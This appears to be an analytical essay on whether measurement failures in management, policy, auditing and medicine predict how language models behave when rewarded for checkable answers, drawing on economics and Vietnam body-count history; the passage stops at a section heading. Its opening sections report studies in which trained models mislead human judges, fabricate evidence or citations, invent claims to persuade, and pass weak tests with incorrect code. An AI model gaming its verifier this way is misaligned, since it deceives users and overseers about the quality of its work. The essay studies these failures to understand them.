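# Do Medicine, Auditing and Management Predict How AI Behaves When Rewarded for Checkable Answers?

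## Checkability rewards and the four precedents

A language model is an AI system that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities it assigns to the possibilities. Developers shape those probabilities through training, partly with rewards, which are numerical scores that determine which kinds of answer become more likely. A checkability reward is higher when the model's output is easier to verify or passes more checks. Developers hope that such rewards will make models more trustworthy. Critics expect models to drift toward whatever is measurable, as institutions judged by measurable results have often done. They usually cite four precedents: the McNamara fallacy in management, Campbell's law in social policy, checklist compliance in auditing and evidence hierarchies in medicine.

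### How a reward changes a model

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, runs in a loop. The model receives a question and writes several answers. A verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

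*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version of the method in which each answer is compared with the others in its group. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so their advantages are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Training makes the text of the first two answers more probable and that of the last two less probable, with a limit on how far a single step can go. The calculation ignores the reason for a score, so an answer that earns 0.9 by being right is reinforced as much as one that earns 0.9 because the verifier missed an error. A quality that isn't scored affects training only if it happens to accompany one that is.

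For general-purpose assistants, the scores first came from human opinion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) outlines the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their ratings, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores because human raters are too slow and expensive to score every attempt. The reward model's score is thus a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the thing wanted. It approximates the opinion of a hurried rater, which itself only approximates correctness.

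### Forms of checkability reward

The simplest checkability reward is a test with a known result. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one; in programming, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small trials with known correct outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that these deterministic checks need a verifiable right answer. Most questions people ask don't have one, so developers have built looser checks for them.

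One of these rewards measures the share of an answer's claims that have support. Chen and colleagues use an automatic checker called VeriScore, in which a language model splits an answer into single claims, searches the web for evidence on each and checks whether the evidence supports it. If an answer makes T claims and F of them pass, its factual score is F/(T+1), where the added 1 avoids division by zero. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a related reward for search agents, which are models that look things up before answering. A judge model rates from 0 to 1 how fully the cited documents cover the steps needed to reach the answer. It also deducts points for irrelevant citations, because an agent could otherwise score well on coverage by citing every document it had retrieved.

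Verbatim quotation narrows the task further, since a program can confirm that a passage appears word for word in its source, though a reader must still judge whether the passage supports the answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) first trained the model Gopher on rated examples to produce exact quotations, then used reinforcement learning to tune its quoting to human preferences. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) also steered a model toward quotation, in this case from its own training data, by showing it pairs of better and worse outputs instead of using a separate reward model.

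A fourth form rewards solutions that a weaker verifier can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines checkability exactly, by two conditions. Completeness means that the honest "prover" model always produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same class could devise. Real models only approximate these conditions. To get closer to them, the researchers alternated between training a small verifier and training a larger prover on school mathematics problems. The prover played two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did. The verifier then trained on both kinds. In the formal version of the game, any solution that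 fits the prover's role scores higher than any that does not, so a helpful prover cannot make up for a wrong answer by being persuasive. Checkability still sacrificed some accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by training a solver only to be correct and using a separate translator to put its solution into checkable form.

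The most flexible form is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met and adds up the weights of those that are met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that the simple test is a rubric with one criterion, a weight of one and an exact match as the condition. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics mainly as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions that no program can mark. Developers also add rubrics to ordinary tests, for example to penalise a mathematical solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps.

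Verifiers become less precise along this range. A unit test gives the same result every time, but a claim checker or rubric grader is usually a language model, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors.

### Why developers want checks

The case for checkability rewards rests on what happens without them. Wen and colleagues used ordinary human-feedback methods to train models of about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes for each programming problem. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points under one reward model and 6.0 under another on the reading task, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. Correctness barely changed, but the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 points on the reading task and 18 on the programming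 task. They also noticed models cherry-picking or fabricating evidence for wrong answers.

The programming half of that experiment suggests that the remedy is limited too, because a check helps only with what it covers. The reward was already a kind of check. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests available, a rule the researchers chose because their human judges tended to test programs about that lightly. The trained model produced partly incorrect programs that passed the tests the judges wrote.

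Rewarding persuasion directly gives starker results. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in games built from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each game had a fixed list of evidence, and the reward was essentially the rise in a juror model's stated probability of conviction. With a sceptical juror that began at 0.1, one model's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86 over 100 training steps, while its invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical appeal were also associated with larger gains, so the reward did not distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. The mitigations that worked best combined guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for misaligned ones, which in effect added a check.

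Automated judges can have the same weakness as human ones. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model trained on moral arguments scored by an automated judge became more prescriptive and decisive in manner, but its judgement did not improve.

Evidence on citations is less settled. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve openly available models on 900 questions in law, science and medicine. Some models came straight from initial training, and others had been through the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in the later-stage models but not in the early ones, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A simple scoring model, given only the surface features of citations and not whether the works existed, scored the later-stage output higher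 86% of the time because it contained more citations. Naboulsi nonetheless answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". The same pattern could appear if the models were simply following the request for sources, and the study did not vary the reward during training, which a causal test would require.

If answers can win reward by merely looking well supported, the natural response is to open the sources and reward only support that is there. The critics worry about a model that passes this check honestly. Suppose someone asks whether to move a parent with early dementia into a care home now or wait a year. The model replies with ten accurate, sourced facts about fees, staffing and the usual course of the disease, but omits the judgement the person needed, which is that waiting looks riskier than moving, given what they have described. Under the F/(T+1) formula, the ten facts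 score 10/11, or about 0.91. If the checker counts the judgement as an eleventh claim and finds no document to support it, the score falls to 10/12, or about 0.83. If the checker ignores the judgement, including it does not raise the score.

Chen and colleagues point out that a model could recite one accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question and score very well on both factuality and detail. In an early experiment, they asked their own model who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore adds a term for relevance and overall quality, which another language model judges.

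### The McNamara fallacy

Robert McNamara, president of Ford and then US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, was known in both posts for managing by numbers. The social scientist Daniel Yankelovich named the fallacy after him and described it in four steps. The first is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich considered fine as far as it goes. The second is to disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he called "artificial and misleading". The third is to presume that what is hard to measure is unimportant, which he called "blindness". The fourth is to say that it does not exist, which he called "suicide".

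Writers commonly credit the passage to a 1972 text, *Corporate Priorities*, as Stavrow does in *The McNamara Fallacy*, but it seems to have been printed earlier. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* cites page 26 of the trade magazine *Sales Management* for 15 November 1971, in the article "Interpreting the New Life Styles". The two versions differ by a few words, so Yankelovich may have reused the passage, in which case both citations are right and the 1971 printing came first.

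Yankelovich's article drew on his own experience. According to Jono's newsletter post *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich had given Ford research on small cars that included both statistics and findings about what such cars meant to people. The company dropped the findings about meaning and kept the less significant demographic figures. The best-known illustration of the pattern is the use of enemy body counts to track progress in Vietnam. The four steps are an observer's description, however, and Yankelovich offered no test of how often the first step leads to the fourth.

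### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, presented a version of his law at a conference in Hungary in 1974 and published it in December 1976 in an occasional paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. According to the law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people come under to falsify it. Relying on the indicator also tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", though people who quote the law often leave out this second part.

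Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, illustrate both halves of Campbell's law. Some departments under pressure to raise the rate made it inaccurate by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. The pressure also undermined justice through plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell drew other examples from Soviet factories and school tests, and described his evidence as predominantly anecdotal.

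Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. AI researchers cite it more often than the longer Campbell's law, but in this form it covers only the first half of Campbell's. The second half is that targeting a measure also damages the process it was meant to track, which is worse than losing a reliable measure.

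### Checklist compliance

An audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts that ends in a judgement about whether they give a fair picture. Auditors reach that judgement through required procedures, and they document each one so that a reviewer or regulator can inspect the file. Checklist compliance means completing and recording every procedure without asking whether the results show that the accounts give a fair picture. For example, an auditor may confirm that a large sales contract exists and has the right signatures, tick the item, and never ask why the customer signed it on the last day of the financial year.

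Every tick in such an audit file can be true. Auditing is therefore the closest institutional parallel to the rubric reward, which also adds up separate items instead of making an overall judgement. There is also a strong case for checklists, because they stop people from forgetting things and let an outsider see what the auditor did.

### Evidence hierarchies

Medicine ranks types of study by how much their results deserve trust. A common ranking puts systematic reviews of randomised trials first, followed by single randomised trials, then observational studies, which compare patients who were not randomly assigned to treatments, and finally case reports and expert opinion. The reasoning is sound, because random assignment guards against the possibility that healthier patients chose one treatment more often, and an expert's opinion lacks that protection even when the expert is confident.

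Critics object when a ranking of answers also starts to influence which questions researchers ask. A trial can test a new pill far more easily than a better way of talking to dying patients, so funding, guidelines and attention may go to the pill. Critics also complain about surrogate endpoints, which are quickly measured outcomes, such as tumour shrinkage, that stand in for survival or quality of life. A treatment may improve a surrogate without improving what patients care about.

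### Neglect, gaming and surrogation

All four precedents concern measurability bias, a shift of effort, content or belief toward what someone measures and away from what people want but do not measure. Critics tend to cite them together, as though they all showed the same thing, but the shift can happen in three ways, which require different evidence and remedies.

Neglect occurs when people really do the measured work but the unmeasured work suffers. In an example from Campbell's paper, an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on those who were easiest to place. The placements were genuine, but the people who most needed help went without it. Gaming means raising the measure without doing the work it is supposed to indicate, as when police leave complaints off the books. Surrogation is a change of belief, in which people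 come to treat the measure as if it were the goal. An officer who hides complaints knows that the clearance rate is not the same thing as public safety, whereas a manager at Yankelovich's third step no longer distinguishes the measure from the goal.

Investigators can detect gaming by comparing the rewarded measure with an independent measure of the same work, since the two will differ. That comparison doesn't reveal neglect, so they also have to examine the work that nobody was counting. To detect surrogation, they have to look at what people choose or believe once the measure no longer brings them any reward.

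The four precedents involve different mixes of neglect, surrogation and gaming. Yankelovich's steps run from neglect to surrogation and involve no cheating. Campbell's examples are mostly gaming. Checklist compliance is mainly neglect of judgement, but it also involves surrogation where auditors come to see a complete file as a good audit. The medical precedent involves both neglected questions and endpoints that doctors may mistake for health.

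AI researchers commonly use the term "reward hacking" when a trained model raises its reward while moving away from what its designers wanted. The term covers both neglect and gaming. An agent that cites every document it retrieved is gaming a coverage score, and a stricter verifier can stop it. The ten sourced facts about dementia care are a case of neglect. All ten would pass the strictest source check, so a better fact-checker would not change that answer's score.

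## What economic theory predicts when only some work can be measured

Economists have long studied neglect in jobs where the employer can measure only some of the work and bases pay on that part. Their models predict when rewarding the measurable part will damage the rest and when it will improve both. The critics' general warning about measurement does not distinguish these cases, so almost any result would fit it.

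### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard model. It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Earlier models of pay had mostly treated a job as a single task, so they could not account for the opponents' argument.

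Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore split the teacher's effort into t₁, spent on basic skills, and t₂, spent on higher-order thinking. The school gains a benefit, B, and the teacher bears a cost, C, in time and fatigue. Both B and C depend on t₁ and t₂. Test scores measure t₁ with some random error, and nothing measures t₂. Pay is a fixed salary plus the score multiplied by a bonus rate, α₁. The teacher chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize pay minus C, and the school sets α₁ knowing this.

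The outcome depends on whether extra work on one task makes extra work on the other harder or easier. Economists call the tasks substitutes if it becomes harder, as when both draw on the same lesson time, and complements if it becomes easier, as when preparing a reading exercise also does half the preparation for a class discussion. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that teachers teach some higher-order thinking without any bonus for it, because otherwise a bonus for basic skills could not displace it.

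As long as the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate satisfies:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

In the top line, B₁ is the benefit of a little more measured work and B₂ is the benefit of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, so it is positive when the tasks compete and negative when they help each other. C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further unmeasured work rises as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The whole top line is the benefit of another unit of measured work minus the benefit of the unmeasured work it displaces.

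The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is unreliable. In it, σ₁² is the variance of the random error in the scores, and r is how strongly the teacher dislikes an uncertain income. C₁₁ is how steeply the cost of measured work rises, and the bracket adjusts it for the teacher's freedom to rebalance the two tasks. The steeper that cost, the less a bonus changes what the teacher does. If the scores contain no error, the denominator equals 1, but the numerator still subtracts the displaced work.

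When the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, the formula's numerator is negative, and the school would do best to penalise good scores even though basic skills are valuable. If teachers can lower scores without effort, they would escape any such penalty, so the best policy would be to offer no bonus. The formula has no separate term for the extra value the school gets when both tasks are done together. The unmeasured task is protected if work on the measured task makes it easier for the teacher, which doesn't follow from the school wanting both.

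### A worked example

A simple example shows how much the link between the tasks matters. Let t₁ and t₂ be the worker's effort on each task, relative to what the worker would supply without a bonus, so that a negative number means less effort than that. The value of the work is t₁ + t₂, and its cost to the worker is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + g·t₁·t₂, where g lies between −1 and 1. The tasks compete if g is positive and help each other if it is negative. The employer measures t₁ without error and pays a reward a for each unit of it, but pays nothing for t₂.

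The worker maximises a·t₁ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − g·t₁·t₂. At the maximum, a small change in either effort brings no further gain, which gives two equations:

a − t₁ − g·t₂ = 0

−t₂ − g·t₁ = 0

From the second equation, t₂ = −g·t₁. Putting that into the first gives t₁ = a/(1 − g²), and therefore t₂ = −g·a/(1 − g²). The value of the work is then a/(1 + g) and its cost is a²/(2(1 − g²)). The reward itself only moves money from employer to worker, so the net gain to the two together is value minus cost:

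net gain = a/(1 + g) − a²/(2(1 − g²))

| Link between tasks | Reward a | t₁ | t₂ | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete (g = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | +0.17 |
| Compete (g = 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Compete (g = 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Help each other (g = −0.5) | 1.0 | 1.33 | +0.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 | +1.33 |
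| Help each other (g = −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.00 | +1.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | +1.50 |

The net gain is largest at a = 1 − g, which matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for these numbers. When the tasks compete, the best reward is 0.5, and paying the measured task its full value of 1 reduces the net gain to zero. When the tasks complement each other, the best reward is 1.5, more than the measured task is worth by itself, because the reward also increases unmeasured work.

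In the competing rows, the value of the work keeps rising with the reward, and the loss arises because the worker spends more effort than the extra output is worth. A language model doesn't get tired, so this loss may have no counterpart in training. The loss is more direct if the unmeasured task matters more. If each unit of t₂ is worth three units of t₁ and g = 0.5, the value becomes (t₁ + 3t₂), or −0.67a, so the output itself gets worse as soon as there is any reward and keeps getting worse as the reward grows.

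Tasks compete most strongly when the worker has one pool of attention and can move it freely between them. Any reward for the measured task then draws all the attention there. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The words in a tightly limited answer resemble that pool, since each sentence used for a sourced fact can't be used for judgement.

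Some actual contracts fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. This is evidence about which contracts firms choose, but the unmeasured work could be fine under either one.

### Ways to protect unmeasured work

An employer can encourage a task either by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it, as Holmstrom (2018) says in his Nobel lecture slides. When an important task is hard to measure, weak incentives or none may be best.

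Another remedy is to divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, then reward the first worker strongly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* similarly divides the work between a solver and a translator.

Choosing a different worker may also help. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) considers a company board that can measure profit better than social and environmental impact. If the board hires a chief executive who cares more about impact than it does, it can reward profit strongly and rely on that concern to keep the executive from neglecting impact too much. By analogy, developers might be able to reward a model more strongly for citations if earlier training had inclined it towards frank advice.

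The most obvious remedy is to measure the neglected task. In the worked example with g = 0.5, a reward of 1 on t₁ alone produced no net gain. Adding a reward of 0.5 on t₂ returns t₂ to its unpaid level and raises the net gain to 0.5. A reward of 1 on both brings each effort to 0.67 and the net gain to 0.67, the maximum for any combination of rewards.

Those figures assume that the measure of t₂ can't be gamed. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) deals with a manager who can raise a poor measure without raising the output behind it. Stronger incentives on the poorly measured task then lead to more gaming and a worse allocation of resources, so rewarding a weak measure of a neglected quality can add gaming to the original problem of neglect.

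### Noise and distortion

Random error and missing tasks occupy different parts of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, and people often confuse them when they judge a measure. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains the difference using work by the economist George Baker. Suppose two kinds of effort contribute to the value of the work at rates f₁ and f₂, and to the measure at rates m₁ and m₂:

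value = f₁·t₁ + f₂·t₂ + random error

measure = m₁·t₁ + m₂·t₂ + a different random error

Noise is the error in the measure, and distortion is a mismatch between the two sets of rates. If the value is t₁ + t₂ and the measure records only t₁, the reward leads to neglect of t₂. If the value is t₁ alone and the measure records t₁ + t₂, the reward also goes to work that contributes nothing, which is the simplest form of gaming.

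Each pair of rates can be drawn as an arrow, with the first rate along one axis and the second along the other. The angle θ between the arrows shows the distortion. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, and for whom working on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, the best bonus rate is (length of f / length of m) × cos θ. The ratio of lengths corrects for a measure that moves too much or too little. The cosine reduces the bonus as the angle grows, and at a right angle the best bonus is zero.

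In the model, that bonus captures a share cos²θ of the gain that a perfectly aligned measure would bring. If an exact measure covers one of two equally valuable tasks, the angle is 45 degrees and the share is a half. If the uncovered task is worth three times as much per unit of effort, the share is a tenth. Repeating the measurement or hiring a more careful checker reduces the noise but does not change the angle.

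Baker argues that a measure can track value closely and still be a bad thing to reward, a lesson Gibbons summarises as "alignment is more important than noise". A division's accounting earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings has no reason to invest for the long run.

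A developer who tests a claim checker by comparing its scores with expert ratings faces the same problem. If people who cite carefully also tend to judge well, the scores will agree with the ratings even though the checker doesn't measure judgement. Training on the checker's scores can then break the correlation between careful citation and good judgement that produced the agreement.

### Objectives that leave something out

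*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who write contracts. Both have to express an intention, as a reward function or as contract terms, and both leave part of it out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how bad the outcome can become if the designer leaves the system to pursue that incomplete objective.

In the model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. The features share a resource limit, so once the system reaches that limit, it can increase one feature only by reducing another. The system keeps raising its score on the objective until no further increase is possible.

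If the system settles at a final state, every feature omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could lower one of those features slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

A low level of the omitted features may still be acceptable overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the total value to the person must fall below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which they state precisely by requiring certain sets of states to be compact. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall very low. When both conditions hold, the loss occurs whichever features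 the designer included and however the system searches.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system, which chooses what to show people online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. An objective that includes only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. They start the system from a simple ranking with high diversity and well-being. Total value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point, and the same happens for every pair of features they put in the objective.

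The example also shows that the theorem's strongest conclusion, unlimited harm, does not always apply. The loss stops at 14.1 because lowering diversity below zero would save no resources. A written answer often has a similar floor, since it cannot contain less than no judgement. Harm can be unlimited only if an omitted quality, such as the safety of the advice, can become very bad. The theorem also describes a search carried to its end, whereas a training run may stop while the total is still rising. Because the resource limit eventually makes every feature compete, the theorem cannot show when rewarded and unrewarded qualities help each other.

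Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first is for the system to hold constant the features omitted from its objective. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the designer would need to protect a long list of features, some of them unknown. The second is for the designer to revise the objective at intervals, each time including the features that currently bring the most value per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

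### Variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure and its goal can come apart.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so the highest scores reflect luck as well as merit. If merit and luck vary equally, a candidate who scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It treats this variant as the easiest to handle because a statistician can discount extreme scores, but Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. The two positions are compatible because discounting corrects the forecast of how well a tall player will do but does not help find a better player of ordinary height.

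The extremal variant appears when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relation between its readings and storm damage changes in the most damaging storms. According to *Embedded Agency*, this variant is harder to anticipate because the behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

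A causal failure occurs when someone interferes with the process that linked the measure to the goal. For example, scores on two school tests may be correlated because both reflect general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill, each score becomes a poorer guide to the other, and if the teacher changes the grades directly, the link is lost entirely.

The adversarial variant involves someone else with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the story, possibly legendary, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. They also describe a case without any such trick, in which an incentive leads someone to pursue the measure so hard that it becomes less closely related to the goal. Training by reward fits this case because repeated adjustments push a model towards unusually high scores.

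Breeding cobras and changing grades are examples of gaming. Neglect fits best in the extremal category. Among ordinary answers, those with more sources may also show better judgement, but an answer that devotes nearly all its space to sources is outside the range where that pattern held.

The damage depends on the errors in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. A checker's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the effects of training on its scores, because training steers the model toward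 the rare answers that the checker badly overrates.

### The measurability gap

All these models take as given which qualities can be measured. In practice, a developer chooses what to check partly by cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory of AI around that cost. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The measurability gap is the resulting difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify.

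The costs of automating and verifying work divide it into four zones. Some tasks are cheap to automate and affordable to verify, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take these over safely. Others are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and a company may still gain by using the unchecked output while other people bear the risk. The other two zones cover work that is expensive to automate, whether or not it is affordable to verify. Early commercial uses such as chat, images and short pieces of code fit the theory because a person can check each result in seconds.

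Applied to rewards for checkable answers, the theory suggests that the unmeasured share of a task grows as models take on longer and harder work. A developer could respond cheaply by using one model to check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence because the two models may share blind spots. In Baker's terms, an automatic checker reduces noise but may leave the distortion unchanged.

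The prediction that the gap will widen rests on assumptions about two cost curves, and AI could also lower the cost of human checking. Catalini and colleagues themselves describe AI as a way to turn previously unstructured activity into data that people can measure. Whether the gap widens depends on which of the two costs falls faster, which can't be determined from their theory alone.

### Five predictions

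The models lead to five predictions about people and AI systems that receive rewards for measured work:

1. Unrewarded qualities decline when they compete with rewarded ones. The decline should be greatest where space, time or attention is fixed, and small or absent where the worker or model can add one quality without giving up another.

2. Unrewarded qualities improve when they complement rewarded ones. If breaking an argument into steps makes it both easier to check and easier to learn from, a reward for checkable steps should improve the teaching as well. A finding that every unrewarded quality declines, whatever its link to the reward, would count against the multitask model.

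3. Where qualities compete, harm grows with the strength of the reward. In AI training, the nearest equivalents of strength are the weight on the checkable part of the reward and the length of training. A weak reward can still bring a net gain, so an experiment at a single strength cannot test this prediction.

4. A more accurate check does not cure an incomplete one. Better accuracy should reduce gaming that depends on the checker's mistakes, but it should leave neglect in place. It could even increase neglect if the developer responds to the better check by rewarding it more strongly.

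5. Adding a measure of the neglected quality helps. The improvement should appear in an independent assessment of that quality as well as in the new score, because a rise in the new score alone could be gaming.

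## Case histories from war and business

The United States sent large ground forces to South Vietnam in 1965 to defend its government against communist North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, and withdrew in January 1973. The familiar story behind the McNamara fallacy is that American leaders lost sight of the war because they were counting corpses. That story can be checked against surviving records and officers' later testimony.

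### Why the army counted the dead

In Normandy in 1944, Allied commanders could follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its results in Vietnam, lists what the commanders could count: troops ashore, territory held and Germans killed or captured. As those numbers rose, the Allies moved closer to victory. Vietnam had no front line, and holding ground was a poor measure of who was winning.

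The strategy suggested a substitute. According to Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, Washington never allowed the army to launch large ground invasions of Laos or North Vietnam, so commanders put much of their hope in attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave the American commander, General William Westmoreland, several goals for the year, including reaching that rate of killing and increasing the share of the population living in secure areas. Westmoreland treated the goals as a sequence, with attrition first. Under that plan it made sense to count enemy dead, because the balance between enemy deaths and replacements was supposed to decide the war.

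McNamara's own role is less clear than the name "McNamara fallacy" suggests. Moïse doubts that the military would have relied much less on statistics without him, and its briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left. In October 1963, State Department analysts used the kind of figures McNamara trusted to show, correctly, that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked Rusk to make sure it never happened again, though by December he had accepted the conclusion. His initial resistance to accurate figures was nearly the reverse of the fallacy named after him.

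### Officers who reported their own results

After a battle in Vietnam, the unit that fought it reported how many enemy bodies it had counted. Headquarters then added 28 losses for every 100 reported dead, and by 1967 it was adding 35, to allow for wounded soldiers who would die later or never fight again. The officers who supplied the count needed a high one to be promoted. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion there and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled superiors radioing for a body count he didn't have and telling him to make one up. He would eventually say 250, to which headquarters, at the 1967 rate, would have added another 88 losses.

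Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, tried to find out how common such reports were. In September 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, promising them anonymity, and he published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Jones's review for the US Army War College and Old Hickory's Weblog's *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007) both give the response rate as 64%, which is about 111 generals. Of those who replied, 61% said that the body count was "often inflated", and 55% called the ratio of enemy to American dead a misleading guide to progress. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces some of their comments. One general wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had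 died on missions to count bodies.

Junior officers were at least as blunt in the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970). The army's chief of staff ordered the study, which drew on questionnaires and seminars with about 450 officers. They repeatedly described an ambitious commander who would soon move on, was absorbed in producing statistics and was too busy to listen to subordinates. According to Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, young combat officers told the researchers that superiors had given them quotas and sent them back to recount until they had enough bodies. The study recommended that the army remove statistical competition between units wherever possible and mark inspections as pass or fail. These changes amount to the weaker incentives Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure.

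Neither survey measured how inaccurate the counts were. The War College surveyed students and staff at army schools rather than a random sample, and more than a third of Kinnard's generals did not reply. Those who did could also misjudge the war, since 65% of them rated the South Vietnamese army as adequate or better a few months before it collapsed. Still, these officers were describing misconduct in their own profession, often under their own command, and had little reason to exaggerate it. The surveys are good evidence that false reporting was widespread and that officers blamed the pressure to produce numbers.

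### A defence of the body count

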